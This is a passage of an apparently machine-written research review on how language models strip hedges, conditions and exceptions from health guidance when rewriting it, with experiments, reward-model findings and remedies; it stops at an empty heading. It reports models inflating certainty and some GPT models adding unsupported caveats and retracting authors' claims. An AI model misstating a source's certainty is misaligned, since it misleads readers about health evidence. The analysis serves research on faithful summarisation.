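Bott and colleagues asked readers how confident the researchers seemed, not whether the readers believed the finding. Each reader also saw stories with and without caveats, which makes the difference easier to notice than it would be for someone reading a single chatbot answer.

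### What stated uncertainty does to trust

Communicators often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. The first experiment covered UK unemployment, tigers in India and global temperature, so the results may not carry over to health advice.

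In the unemployment version, everyone read an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Averaged over the three topics, trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the drop with the verbal statement was statistically significant. The verbal statement also lowered trust in the writers of the report slightly, from 4.55 to 4.19, but the second experiment did not reproduce that effect.

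The second experiment also varied the amount of uncertainty. People read that the figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower, or saw ranges of different widths. The version they saw had little effect on how uncertain they thought the number was, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Van der Bles and colleagues' readers noticed the presence of uncertainty much more readily than its amount. If the same is true of health advice, many readers would miss the difference between "may" and "probably" but would still react if all the hedges were removed.

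### What readers assume when nobody mentions quality

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a direct test of a missing qualifier in public health. Its researchers adapted an infographic from *The Lancet* about eye protection and COVID-19, which gave the chance of infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. The original included a rating of low certainty for this evidence.

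In their second experiment, 1,191 Americans saw the same numbers with the evidence labeled "low" quality, labeled "high" quality, or not labeled at all. These are the average ratings out of 7:

| | "Low" quality | No label | "High" quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear it in busy public places | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

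In the first two rows, the "low" group differed significantly from each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond as if the evidence were of high quality when there is no label.

That is a little too strong, since the unlabeled ratings fall about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". Schneider and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people assume evidence is of middling quality but react more to bad news than to good. Under either explanation, a summary that drops the words "low quality" makes a measure look more effective than the full version does.

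The effect on intentions is less certain. In this experiment, the differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. The first experiment had 949 participants and no unlabeled version. Intentions there averaged 3.47 with the "low" label and 3.85 with the "high" label, a small but statistically significant difference.

These results offer a real argument for plainer wording, since an honest label could discourage some people from using eye protection even if it works. But the lower trust is a reasonable response to weak evidence, and omitting the label would keep readers from making that judgment themselves. Schneider and colleagues treat this as an ethical dilemma, especially in public health, where officials may be trying to persuade as well as inform.

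### Hedges that made almost no difference

Subtle wording can have no effect on readers. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) asked Germans to imagine that they had tinnitus and had already tried several treatments without success. Each person read one of eight summaries of the evidence on an invented drug, Oroxil.

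Some participants read "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus" and others read "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus". In the first group, 15% thought the benefit was proven, compared with 11% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups were almost equally willing to take the drug (3.32 and 3.26 out of 5).

About half of both groups said the drug "may possibly help", so many readers of the firmer version added their own hedge. The two versions were also similar in strength. Adams and colleagues' headline experiments put "can" in the middle group, so the trial didn't test the change from "may reduce" to "reduces". People who have run out of treatments may also be willing to try a new one however the summary describes the evidence.

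Other versions added reasons for doubt, such as small studies or results that the manufacturer hadn't published. One reason was close to a condition: the people in the studies had been exposed to loud noise at work, and it was uncertain whether the results applied to others. None of these reasons on its own significantly changed how effective people thought the drug was. Of the people who read all three, 47% thought the drug was possibly helpful, compared with 56% of those who read only two, but intentions still barely changed. Büchter and colleagues didn't ask people whether they thought the results applied to them.

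They suspect that many readers confuse the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence for it. Every summary included figures on how many people the drug had helped, which may have drawn attention away from the doubts. The doubts also came after the claim. Schneider and colleagues' infographic included figures too, but its label rated the evidence in a single word. A blunt label such as "low quality" may affect readers more than a careful choice of verb, although the two studies also differed in topic and country.

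### GRADE's phrases with lay readers

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel trials in the United States and Norway. Participants read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses helps prevent COVID-19. Different versions of the summary described the uncertainty in GRADE's language, in plain language or not at all, and either included or omitted a margin of error.

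These are the results for the versions without a margin of error:

| Wording | Correct about certainty of benefit, US | Same, Norway | Agreed that not enough is known, US | Same, Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% | 67% | 81% |
| GRADE | 33% | 42% | 80% | 79% |
| Plain | 37% | 53% | 89% | 82% |

When Holst and colleagues combined the results from the two countries, plain language clearly improved both kinds of understanding, but the effect of GRADE's language was inconclusive. Even with plain language, about half of the Norwegians and most of the Americans missed the correct answer on certainty, which was "mixed but more unsure than sure". The test was strict, because people who were too doubtful and answered "very unsure" also got it wrong.

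When the plain version also included a margin of error, correct answers about certainty fell to 28% in the US and 37% in Norway, as more people decided that the evidence was very uncertain. Nearly three-quarters of those who saw a margin of error misunderstood it.

Unlike the tinnitus trial, this one found that stating uncertainty could change people's intentions. When the message had no uncertainty wording and no margin of error, 23% of Norwegians said they would be likely to wear glasses, or recommend wearing them, during a surge in cases. Stating the uncertainty in plain language lowered that share by about 14 percentage points, and using GRADE's language lowered it by about 16. In the US, the uncertainty wording clearly reduced interest only when a margin of error accompanied it, by about 21 points from 36%.

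Earlier research gives little reason to think that the public can tell GRADE's four levels apart. Büchter and colleagues cite a qualitative study in which readers of Cochrane summaries ignored the levels or merged them, whatever words the summaries used. A later trial reported that an improved format helped, but Büchter and colleagues object that people may have matched its stock phrases to the right answers without understanding them. HIET-1 doesn't show whether people can distinguish the levels either, because its overall score combined one question on certainty with nine others. Doctors have trouble with such wording too. Büchter and colleagues also cite a study of physicians in which neither "might" nor "suggest" was clearly better at showing how strong a recommendation was.

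If lay readers don't take "may" to mean low certainty, that weakens one argument for keeping every "may" in a paraphrase. A model could then serve them better by writing "researchers aren't sure about this yet".

### Confident and hedged answers from chatbots

Research on AI advice separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what someone does with the advice. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues in which how much people relied on a model depended on how confident it sounded. Reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about overreliance on overconfident models to languages other than English.

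*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they support the answer only weakly. The second finding is worrying because, in the research reports that Singha Roy and colleagues studied, systems cited real documents for claims stronger than the documents justified. This effect on trust is hard to check outside the laboratory, because chat logs record what users typed next but mostly not what they believed or decided.

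These experiments mostly concern how confident a model sounds about its own answer, which is different from the certainty of the evidence. A chatbot can be right to sound confident that WHO made a conditional recommendation on low-certainty evidence. But if it keeps the confident tone and leaves out "conditional" and "low-certainty", readers may think the confidence applies to the claim about sweeteners.

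### Which effects researchers have tested

The main experiments on written claims measured these reactions:

| Study | Impression of the claim | Belief or trust | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues (headlines) | How causal it sounds | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Generics in science communication* | How widely it applies | Credibility | Self-rated interest in using or sharing it |
| Bott and colleagues | Researchers' confidence | Not tested | Not tested |
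| Van der Bles and colleagues | How uncertain it is | Trust in the number and its source | Not tested |
| Schneider and colleagues | Not tested | Trust and perceived effectiveness | Intention |
| Büchter and colleagues | Strength of the evidence | Perceived effectiveness | Intention |
| Holst and colleagues | Certainty and sufficiency of the evidence | Perceived benefit and harm | Intention |

None of these studies recorded what people did afterward. The experiments also dealt almost entirely with certainty. None gave people official advice with an exception that applied to some of them and then asked them whether they should follow it.

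A trial that Holst and colleagues cite shows that wording can affect such decisions. It compared the official instructions for a home COVID-19 test with a version that its researchers had redesigned and tested on readers. When quarantine was the right choice, 33% of people given the official instructions failed to choose it, compared with 14% of those given the redesigned ones. But the two versions differed in many ways, so the result doesn't show the effect of any single qualifier.

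### The missing trial

A trial to answer this question would be simple to design. Researchers would give people the same official advice with and without its qualifiers, then test whether they know if it applies to them and record what they do next.

WHO's sweetener guideline would suit this experiment well. One group could read a basic version that tells people not to use sweeteners to control their weight. A second group's version would restore WHO's "suggests" and the low certainty of the evidence, a third's would restore the exception for people with diabetes, and a fourth's would restore all of these. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the hedges from that of the exception. A fifth group could read a chatbot's actual summary, to show how much harm real omissions do.

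Half of the participants should have diabetes, and each person should see only one version. The main question would be "Does this advice apply to you?" For people with diabetes, the right answer is no, whichever version they read. If the exception matters, more of them will answer wrongly when it is missing. The other half would show whether including the exception causes problems, such as leading people without diabetes to think the advice doesn't apply to them.

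Scoring what people do takes more care because WHO's recommendation is conditional. Someone without diabetes who keeps using sweeteners hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The researchers could check whether such people knew that the decision was open and that the evidence was weak. They could ask people with diabetes a few weeks later whether they had switched from sweeteners back to sugar because of the advice.

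The same design should also test a strong recommendation, such as taking folate in pregnancy, by adding unnecessary hedges instead of removing necessary ones. If women who read that folate "might be worth discussing" started taking it later than those who read the official wording, that would provide the direct evidence against over-hedging that is now missing.

The trial would need about 77 people with diabetes for each version to detect a gap as large as the one in the test-kit trial, 33% against 14%. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Detecting a smaller gap, 24% against 14%, would take about 240 people per version. A trial that followed people for weeks would need more, because some would drop out.

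## Why models drop hedges

How developers can get models to keep hedges depends on why models drop them. If models cut hedges to save space, longer summaries would help. If training has rewarded firm answers because people like them, developers would have to change the training. Researchers have tested some of the proposed causes directly, but there is hardly any evidence from studies of rewriting for the most popular one.

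### Length and chance

A model that shortens a text may cut hedges as the least necessary words. If that is the main cause, shorter rewrites should sound more certain, and rewrites as long as the source should sound no more certain than it does.

Belem and colleagues confirmed only the first prediction. Shorter outputs were more likely to inflate certainty, but news rewriting still inflated it more than paraphrasing did after they controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the model used. For several models, about 45% to 55% of news rewrites within one word of the source's length still sounded more certain than the source. A model can strengthen a claim without shortening it, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did when it paraphrased "We show" as "Our analysis proves" in a sentence that came out one word longer.

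Du and colleagues' work with hospital notes is also evidence that shortening alone does not explain the loss of hedges. Concise summaries for clinicians kept the original level of certainty more often than plain-language versions for patients did. Du and colleagues think the audience explains this, since clinicians expect hedged language.

Compression is a better explanation for missing exceptions, because a summary has to leave something out and an exception is often a separate sentence. The length tests covered only single sentences, though, so they can't confirm this.

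Chance is another possible cause, because models normally choose each word with some randomness. Belem and colleagues removed this randomness by making the models always choose the most probable next word. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional shifts were toward greater certainty. These models therefore seem to produce firmer wording by default rather than by chance. However, Peters and Chin-Yee found that less randomness reduced overgeneralization, so chance may affect the scope of a claim more than its certainty.

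### Whether models understand hedges

A model that couldn't tell "possible" from "probable" would fail when someone asked it about the difference, and it would often replace one hedge with another of the wrong strength.

Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages from their hospital notes, with definitions of the five levels of certainty. The model had to quote the words that signaled uncertainty and choose the level. It chose correctly 78.4% of the time. When it rewrote whole documents for patients, the same model preserved the level in only 39% of the findings it kept.

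These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 500 passages had equal numbers from each level and the rewriting test could miss a reworded hedge. But the two tests also produced different kinds of errors. In the classification test, the model was worst at the neighboring levels "possible" and "probable". In the rewriting test, 43% of findings lost their uncertainty altogether, while only about 4% became more certain without becoming definite, so confusion between neighboring levels was probably not the main problem. Du and colleagues suggest that the model can recognize uncertainty but doesn't prioritize it when it has to produce short, fluent text.

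Gemini had more trouble comparing several hedges at once. It ranked two findings correctly by certainty in 86% of cases, but five findings in only 48%. That is still far better than guessing, which would order five findings correctly 1 time in 120. The drop suggests that a guideline with many grades of certainty is harder to handle than a single sentence.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) ran a related test of whether models can choose the right words for a number. They gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and severe drug reactions, each made up of 100 estimates of the event's probability. For each forecast, the model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. A score near 1 meant that stronger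 phrases consistently went with higher numbers.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. Giving the models the summary statistics didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in putting the numbers into words, not in calculating them.

The uncertainty scores may be too low. Models lose points for leaving phrases unused, but even the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so there was good reason not to call any of them "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

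This weakness could matter when a health agency has a model summarize a table of results, because the model must choose the hedges itself. It does not explain well why paraphrases lose hedges, since the source already contains the right words. The models also tended to choose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", which would make claims vague more often than firm.

### Whether models strengthen what they already accept

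A model might drop hedges from claims that match what it learned in training. If so, it would strengthen a cautious sentence about folate preventing birth defects, and weaken a claim it would reject if asked whether it was true.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models' own opinions explain why certainty changes when they rewrite research findings. They asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each finding, then compared the answers with the direction and size of the change in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction for this explanation.

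Familiar phrasing could still play a part, even if agreement doesn't. Belem and colleagues point out that models were probably trained on many general scientific claims and may reproduce the usual wording. Models can't have been trained on many descriptions of one patient's chest X-ray, which would help explain why certainty shifted less often in the X-ray sentences. Public health advice would then be at greater risk, because it makes general claims that many websites repeat.

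The instructions may explain part of that difference more simply. The prompt for paraphrasing research findings included the instruction to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", but the X-ray prompt did not. A model that can't reuse "appears to be" has to find a substitute, and few substitutes have exactly the same strength. That would increase shifts in both directions, though, so it doesn't explain why most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

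### The style of science news

Models learn to write during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text. That text includes science journalism, so models may have picked up its confident tone.

If so, asking for a news story should produce more distortion than asking for a paraphrase, and it did for all five models. The increase was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which adopted journalistic wording such as "Researchers have" and "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "We find".

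Copying journalists can't be the whole explanation, however. Belem and colleagues found that certainty had shifted in 23.9% of the published news sentences they checked, a far lower rate than in any model's versions, although they warn that the comparison is not controlled.

The models also often altered certainty in plain paraphrases of research findings. Scientific writing normally hedges, so a model that only followed genre conventions should have kept those hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) found a similar pattern in machine learning abstracts. Common hedges fell from 1.88 per 1,000 words before language models came into wide use to 1.45 afterward, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" barely changed. Researchers who used models to polish their abstracts may have lost hedges that way, but the field's habits could also have changed.

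Models may instead have a style of their own. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small, varied changes, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction, toward a kind of text that none of the students had written, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. When asked to correct only the grammar of an essay that concluded "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps".

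That shared style isn't always bolder. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model were much more likely to write an essay that took no side. A model can apparently make a text less committed overall while removing the hedges from individual sentences.

### What raters reward

Pretraining alone may not make models assertive. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) found that, in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty with questions. A model that only imitated those sites would hedge its answers.

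After pretraining, developers usually train a model in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without hedges, the main model will learn to avoid hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as a reason that models overgeneralize.

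*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3 (one with pretraining only, one fine-tuned and one preference-trained). It also compared Llama 2 models before and after fine-tuning and preference training. The models answered multiple-choice questions and gave a statement of confidence with each answer. The earlier versions used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the preference-trained versions used more expressions of certainty.

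Zhou and colleagues then used a publicly available reward model to score answers about a country's capital that opened in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with openings such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and answers with uncertain openings scored −1.86. In the human ratings used to train the reward model, expressions of uncertainty were slightly more common in rejected answers than in preferred ones (5.02% against 4.47%), as were expressions of certainty (2.95% against 2.72%).

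Raters therefore seemed to dislike hedges without liking emphatic confidence. Training on such ratings should lead models to delete "possible", as they often did in the hospital notes. It is less clear why this training would lead them to change "show" to "proves".

The gap in the ratings is small, and raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse in other ways. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ruled that out for reward models in *One Bias After Another* by adding only "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise unchanged answers. All five reward models they tested, including the one from Zhou and colleagues' study, scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer. The models' accuracy in choosing right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

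This is strong evidence that reward models penalize doubt a model expresses about its own answer, but they might not penalize a hedge that accurately reports a source. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would be easy to have reward models score two paraphrases of a guideline sentence that are identical except for the hedge.

### Models before and after each stage of training

The problem may begin before preference training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from every training stage. The rate of confident errors on short factual questions rose from 0.28% to 1.16% at supervised fine-tuning, before preference training had started. The study measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, not by its wording. Its results are therefore compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned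 model still hedged, because a model can assign a high probability to an answer and still write "I think".

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to suspect the later stages of training. The researchers told models to avoid a common word or punctuation mark and compared the answers with unrestricted ones. The restrictions made answers from seven models with later training 14% to 48% less comprehensive, but caused no consistent loss in models with only pretraining. Telling the models with later training to hedge for legal reasons also made their answers less thorough. Later training may therefore tie good answers to a few familiar patterns of wording, which hedges disrupt. But banning the word "the" had a similar effect, so the problem isn't specific to expressing doubt.

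*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared versions of four open models to test whether a user's apparent confidence affected how readily the models agreed. The user's confidence had no clear effect on versions that had only been pretrained, but it shifted agreement in all four finished models by 10 to 28 percentage points. Later training evidently changes how models respond to expressions of certainty. But none of these before-and-after comparisons asked a model to paraphrase a hedged text, so it is still unknown whether preference training causes models to drop hedges when they paraphrase.

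### New models that add hedges

Recent GPT models sometimes add too many qualifiers instead of dropping them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT's release. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-5.5 and later versions added clearly more unsupported qualifications than the original authors had used. GPT-6 Astra added the most and retracted 7.9% of the original authors' claims. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none.

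None of the models added such qualifications when the prompt asked only for polishing. A general aversion to hedges can't explain why the same model behaves so differently on the two tasks. Putting a guideline into plain language is probably closer to polishing, so the new caution may do little to preserve WHO's hedges.

Liao and colleagues can't tell what in the training caused this behavior. One possibility is that developers now use other models as graders, and that these graders give higher scores to text with explicit caveats. When Liao and colleagues had the added qualifications removed, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 on a ten-point scale. But *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that adding hedges to confidently worded papers lowered the scores from all three of its AI reviewers.

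The type of hedge may explain the difference. *Style over Substance?* used a program to insert hedges from a word list, while many of the qualifications in Liao and colleagues' study were full statements about what the results didn't show. If graders reward such statements but penalize scattered uses of "may", training could produce models that add caveats at the end of an answer but still drop hedges from earlier sentences. This is speculation, but worth testing on health advice.

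### An experiment to separate the causes

Based on the evidence so far, chance, misunderstanding and prior belief are unlikely to be the main causes of lost hedges. Compression explains some of the loss. Learned style and later training are both still plausible causes, and they overlap because models can also learn style from the example answers used in fine-tuning.

An experiment could separate the possible causes by comparing versions of open models, such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, released from each stage of training. Each version would rewrite the same guideline sentences, some firm and some hedged, as a plain paraphrase and as a news story. Half of the rewrites would have to match the source's length. Models with only pretraining don't follow instructions reliably, so researchers could instead compare the probabilities each version assigns to the same paraphrase with and without its hedge.

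| Result | Cause it would support |
|---|---|
| Hedges disappear mainly when the rewrite is shorter | Compression |
| The pretrained version already favors unhedged wording, especially in news | Style learned in pretraining |
| The loss begins after supervised fine-tuning | Style of the example answers |
| The loss begins or grows after preference training | Raters' dislike of hedges |

Preference training changes many things at once, so the last result wouldn't prove that raters' dislike of hedges was responsible. To test that, researchers could give two copies of a fine-tuned model preference training, one on the original ratings and the other on ratings in which hedges were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. If only the first copy began turning "may reduce" into "reduces", the original ratings would be the cause.

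The result might not apply to the most widely used chatbots. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that recent commercial models resisted leading questions in a way that none of the open models did, possibly because of a training step the open models lack. Only the companies that build those chatbots have the intermediate versions needed to repeat the experiment on them.

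## What keeps hedges and conditions in place

A health agency that drafts leaflets with a commercial chatbot can change the instructions and sometimes the settings, give the model less to rewrite, and check the output, but it can't change how the model was trained. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, mostly on research findings and clinical texts. Each has drawbacks, such as extra staff time, longer text or too much caution.

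### Asking for accuracy

The cheapest remedy is an extra sentence in the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee tried two. One told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, because an earlier study had found that this wording produced the most accurate answers. The other told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. These are the shares of summaries with a generalized conclusion, for the 100 medical abstracts:

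| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Across all the models, the step-by-step prompt made no significant difference. The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek got much worse and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a little better, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

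Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may backfire, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. The prompt's lack of a definition of "inaccuracy" may also matter. Unless the prompt explains that tense and scope count, "Statins reduce heart attacks" can pass for an accurate summary of a trial in which statins reduced them. The missing definition would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

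### Telling the model to keep the hedges

More specific instructions have worked better. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts one at a time, first to keep the meaning, then to add nothing unsupported, and finally not to change the certainty. With all three in place, the share of rewrites with a shift in certainty fell by about a fifth for paraphrases of research findings (from 50.6% to 40.1%) and by about a third for news versions (from 64.3% to 41.9%). The certainty instruction doesn't account for the whole drop, because the first two had already reduced shifts in both directions.

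Du and colleagues gave models a "guarded" prompt for rewriting hospital notes. It told them to rely only on the source, to add no diagnoses or interpretations, and to leave uncertain statements uncertain. Here are the shares of retained findings that kept their original level of certainty:

| Model | For patients, ordinary prompt | For patients, guarded | For clinicians, ordinary prompt | For clinicians, guarded |
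|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 43% | 43% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 46% | 46% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 48% | 44% | 56% |

The guarded prompt produced gains of 7 to 19 percentage points, and the best result was 62.5%. Patients benefited least, although they are the least able to check the evidence themselves. The prompt also led models to keep more of the findings, so the share of all original findings that reached patients with their certainty intact rose from 11–18% to 16–24%.

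Agencies have little reason not to use a longer prompt, since it takes almost no extra effort. But an agency that relied on it alone would still publish many altered claims.

Peters and Chin-Yee propose, but didn't test, a variation in which developers silently add an instruction to report study results in the past tense. This instruction might suit findings, although lay readers in *Generics in science communication* still read past-tense claims quite broadly. It would suit recommendations less well, because "WHO suggested" could make current advice sound as though it had lapsed.

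### Why balanced errors are still errors

Before Belem and colleagues added their instructions, models strengthened the certainty of 39.7% of the news versions and weakened that of 24.6%. Afterward, models strengthened and weakened certainty about equally often. About 42% of the rewrites still differed in certainty from their sources, so the even ratio does not show that the instructions solved the problem.

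Most of the improvement came from models strengthening the advice less often. The share of paraphrases that strengthened it fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that weakened it fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%.

Preventing these errors means reducing the share of claims whose strength changes, even when the average change is zero. Suppose an agency rewrites 100 claims, and 20 come out too firm and 20 too weak by the same amount. The average change (the mean of δ in Belem and colleagues' notation) is zero, but 40 claims are wrong. These errors don't cancel out for readers. Someone who gives up sweeteners because a leaflet overstated the evidence isn't helped by another leaflet that understated the evidence on folate.

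The gains from Du and colleagues' prompt don't seem to come from added doubt. With the guarded prompt, models made fewer than 2% of the retained findings more doubtful, about the same as before. However, the test couldn't detect hedges added to firm positive statements, such as an unqualified diagnosis.

### Turning down the temperature

Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, and a setting of zero removes it. Two studies found opposite effects from lowering the temperature. Certainty distortion became more common when Belem and colleagues lowered it from 1 to zero, but in Peters and Chin-Yee's study the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7.

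The studies used different models. Peters and Chin-Yee made only 400 of their 4,900 summaries at temperature zero, all with models whose temperature they could adjust. They couldn't adjust it for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek or the newer versions of Claude, which they used through ordinary chat websites. Belem and colleagues tested a mostly newer set of models, and the largest increase was in Llama 3.3 70B.

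The tasks and outcomes also differed. Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of whole summaries, while Belem and colleagues measured the certainty of single sentences. A rewrite can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model drops "appeared to" from "In short trials, sweetener users appeared to lose slightly more weight," the new sentence is more certain, but its scope hasn't changed because it is still in the past tense and about short trials. A low temperature could therefore preserve scope while losing hedges.

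That explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could check it by running the same models on the same guideline text at several temperatures and scoring both outcomes. For now, there is no good reason to count on a temperature of zero to protect hedges. Du and colleagues used it throughout, and their models still often dropped the qualifying phrases. Most chat websites also don't let users change the temperature.

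### Storing advice as fields

Another approach is to stop the model from rewriting the qualifiers at all. An agency can store each recommendation as a set of fields, then have ordinary software turn them into sentences. For WHO's sweetener guideline, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and date | World Health Organization, 2023 |
| Population | Everyone except the people listed under exceptions |
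| Action | Not using non-sugar sweeteners |
| Purpose | Controlling weight or lowering the risk of noncommunicable diseases |
| Strength | Conditional |
| Certainty | Low overall |
| Exceptions | People who already have diabetes |
| Not covered | Sugar alcohols, and small amounts of sweetener in medicines and toothpaste |

A template could turn those entries into this:

> In its 2023 guideline, the World Health Organization suggests not using non-sugar sweeteners to control weight or to lower the risk of diseases such as diabetes and heart disease. This advice doesn't cover people who already have diabetes. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence.

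The strength field determines the verb, so "conditional" always produces "suggests" and "strong" always produces "recommends". Each finding would have its own record, with fields for certainty and size of effect that select one of GRADE's standard phrases. For example, a low-certainty increase in risk becomes "may increase". Keeping strength and certainty in separate fields prevents confusion between the two uses of "suggest".

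The agency doesn't have to use GRADE's wording. If lay readers understand "researchers aren't sure about this yet" better than "may", the agency can change the template once to update every leaflet. A chatbot could also use the exceptions field to decide what to ask, such as whether the user has diabetes.

Fixed sentences read stiffly, and filling in their fields takes work. They also can't answer follow-up questions. A model could write an explanation around them, but the explanation might contradict them, so someone would still have to check it.

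### Where extraction fails

Some organizations already publish separate labels for a recommendation's strength and the quality of its evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) gathered 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association, each with both labels. The association has four classes of recommendation: strong, moderate, weak, and no benefit or harm. These don't match GRADE's two grades, so a database should keep the original label rather than translate it.

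For most other guidelines, someone has to extract the fields from the text. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, used models to do this for 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. When human reviewers checked a sample, titles, publication dates and countries were always right. Strength was the least accurate field, fully correct in 94.5% of cases. If the sample is representative, about 1,800 recommendations have a strength entry that is at least partly wrong.

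Some of those errors occurred because the model extracted text that wasn't a recommendation. In one NICE document, it took a sentence about long-term rehabilitation from the committee's comments and treated it as a recommendation. Reviewers scored every field of such entries as zero, including the strength field, where the model had correctly put "none". The true error rate for strength is therefore lower, but treating a comment as a recommendation is also a serious mistake. Tan and colleagues also have no separate field for exceptions, so an exception is kept only if the model includes it in the context or action field.

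In the same study, eight models recognized the content of a recommendation in 71% to 90% of conversations but named the right guideline in only 4% to 30%, so the source field shouldn't be filled in from a model's memory.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) extract each recommendation's exceptions, along with its population, clinical condition, action and, where available, evidence grade. They convert each recommendation into a decision tree and then into a short computer program. To make this possible, they discard any recommendation that doesn't describe a concrete action or can't take the form "if this condition holds, do that".

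That filter could remove much of the advice where hedges matter most. The sweetener recommendation might remain as "if the person doesn't have diabetes, advise against sweeteners". The program would then give everyone without diabetes the same answer, although a conditional recommendation is meant to allow for choice.

A correctly named field can also contain the wrong information. *GUIDE* (2026) provides a detailed list of fields for guideline developers and sensibly separates the evidence from the experts' clinical judgment. But its example entry for "Final Certainty" is "Favours early treatment", which describes the direction of the evidence, not its certainty. A template that relied on that field would have no basis for including or omitting "may".

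Page layout can also garble evidence ratings. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) took its ratings from a PDF with a three-column table. Reading the text from left to right mixed the ratings into the names of the interventions, so extracting them required a tool that recognized the table. The paper's main finding is that the models' internal activity contained information about how strong the evidence for a claim was, but the grades that the models stated did not reliably reflect it. This is another reason to copy a grade from the source rather than ask a model for one.

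Extraction errors are easier to correct than errors in paraphrases, because a person can check eight short fields against a guideline once and every later leaflet can use the corrected record.

### Quoting the guideline

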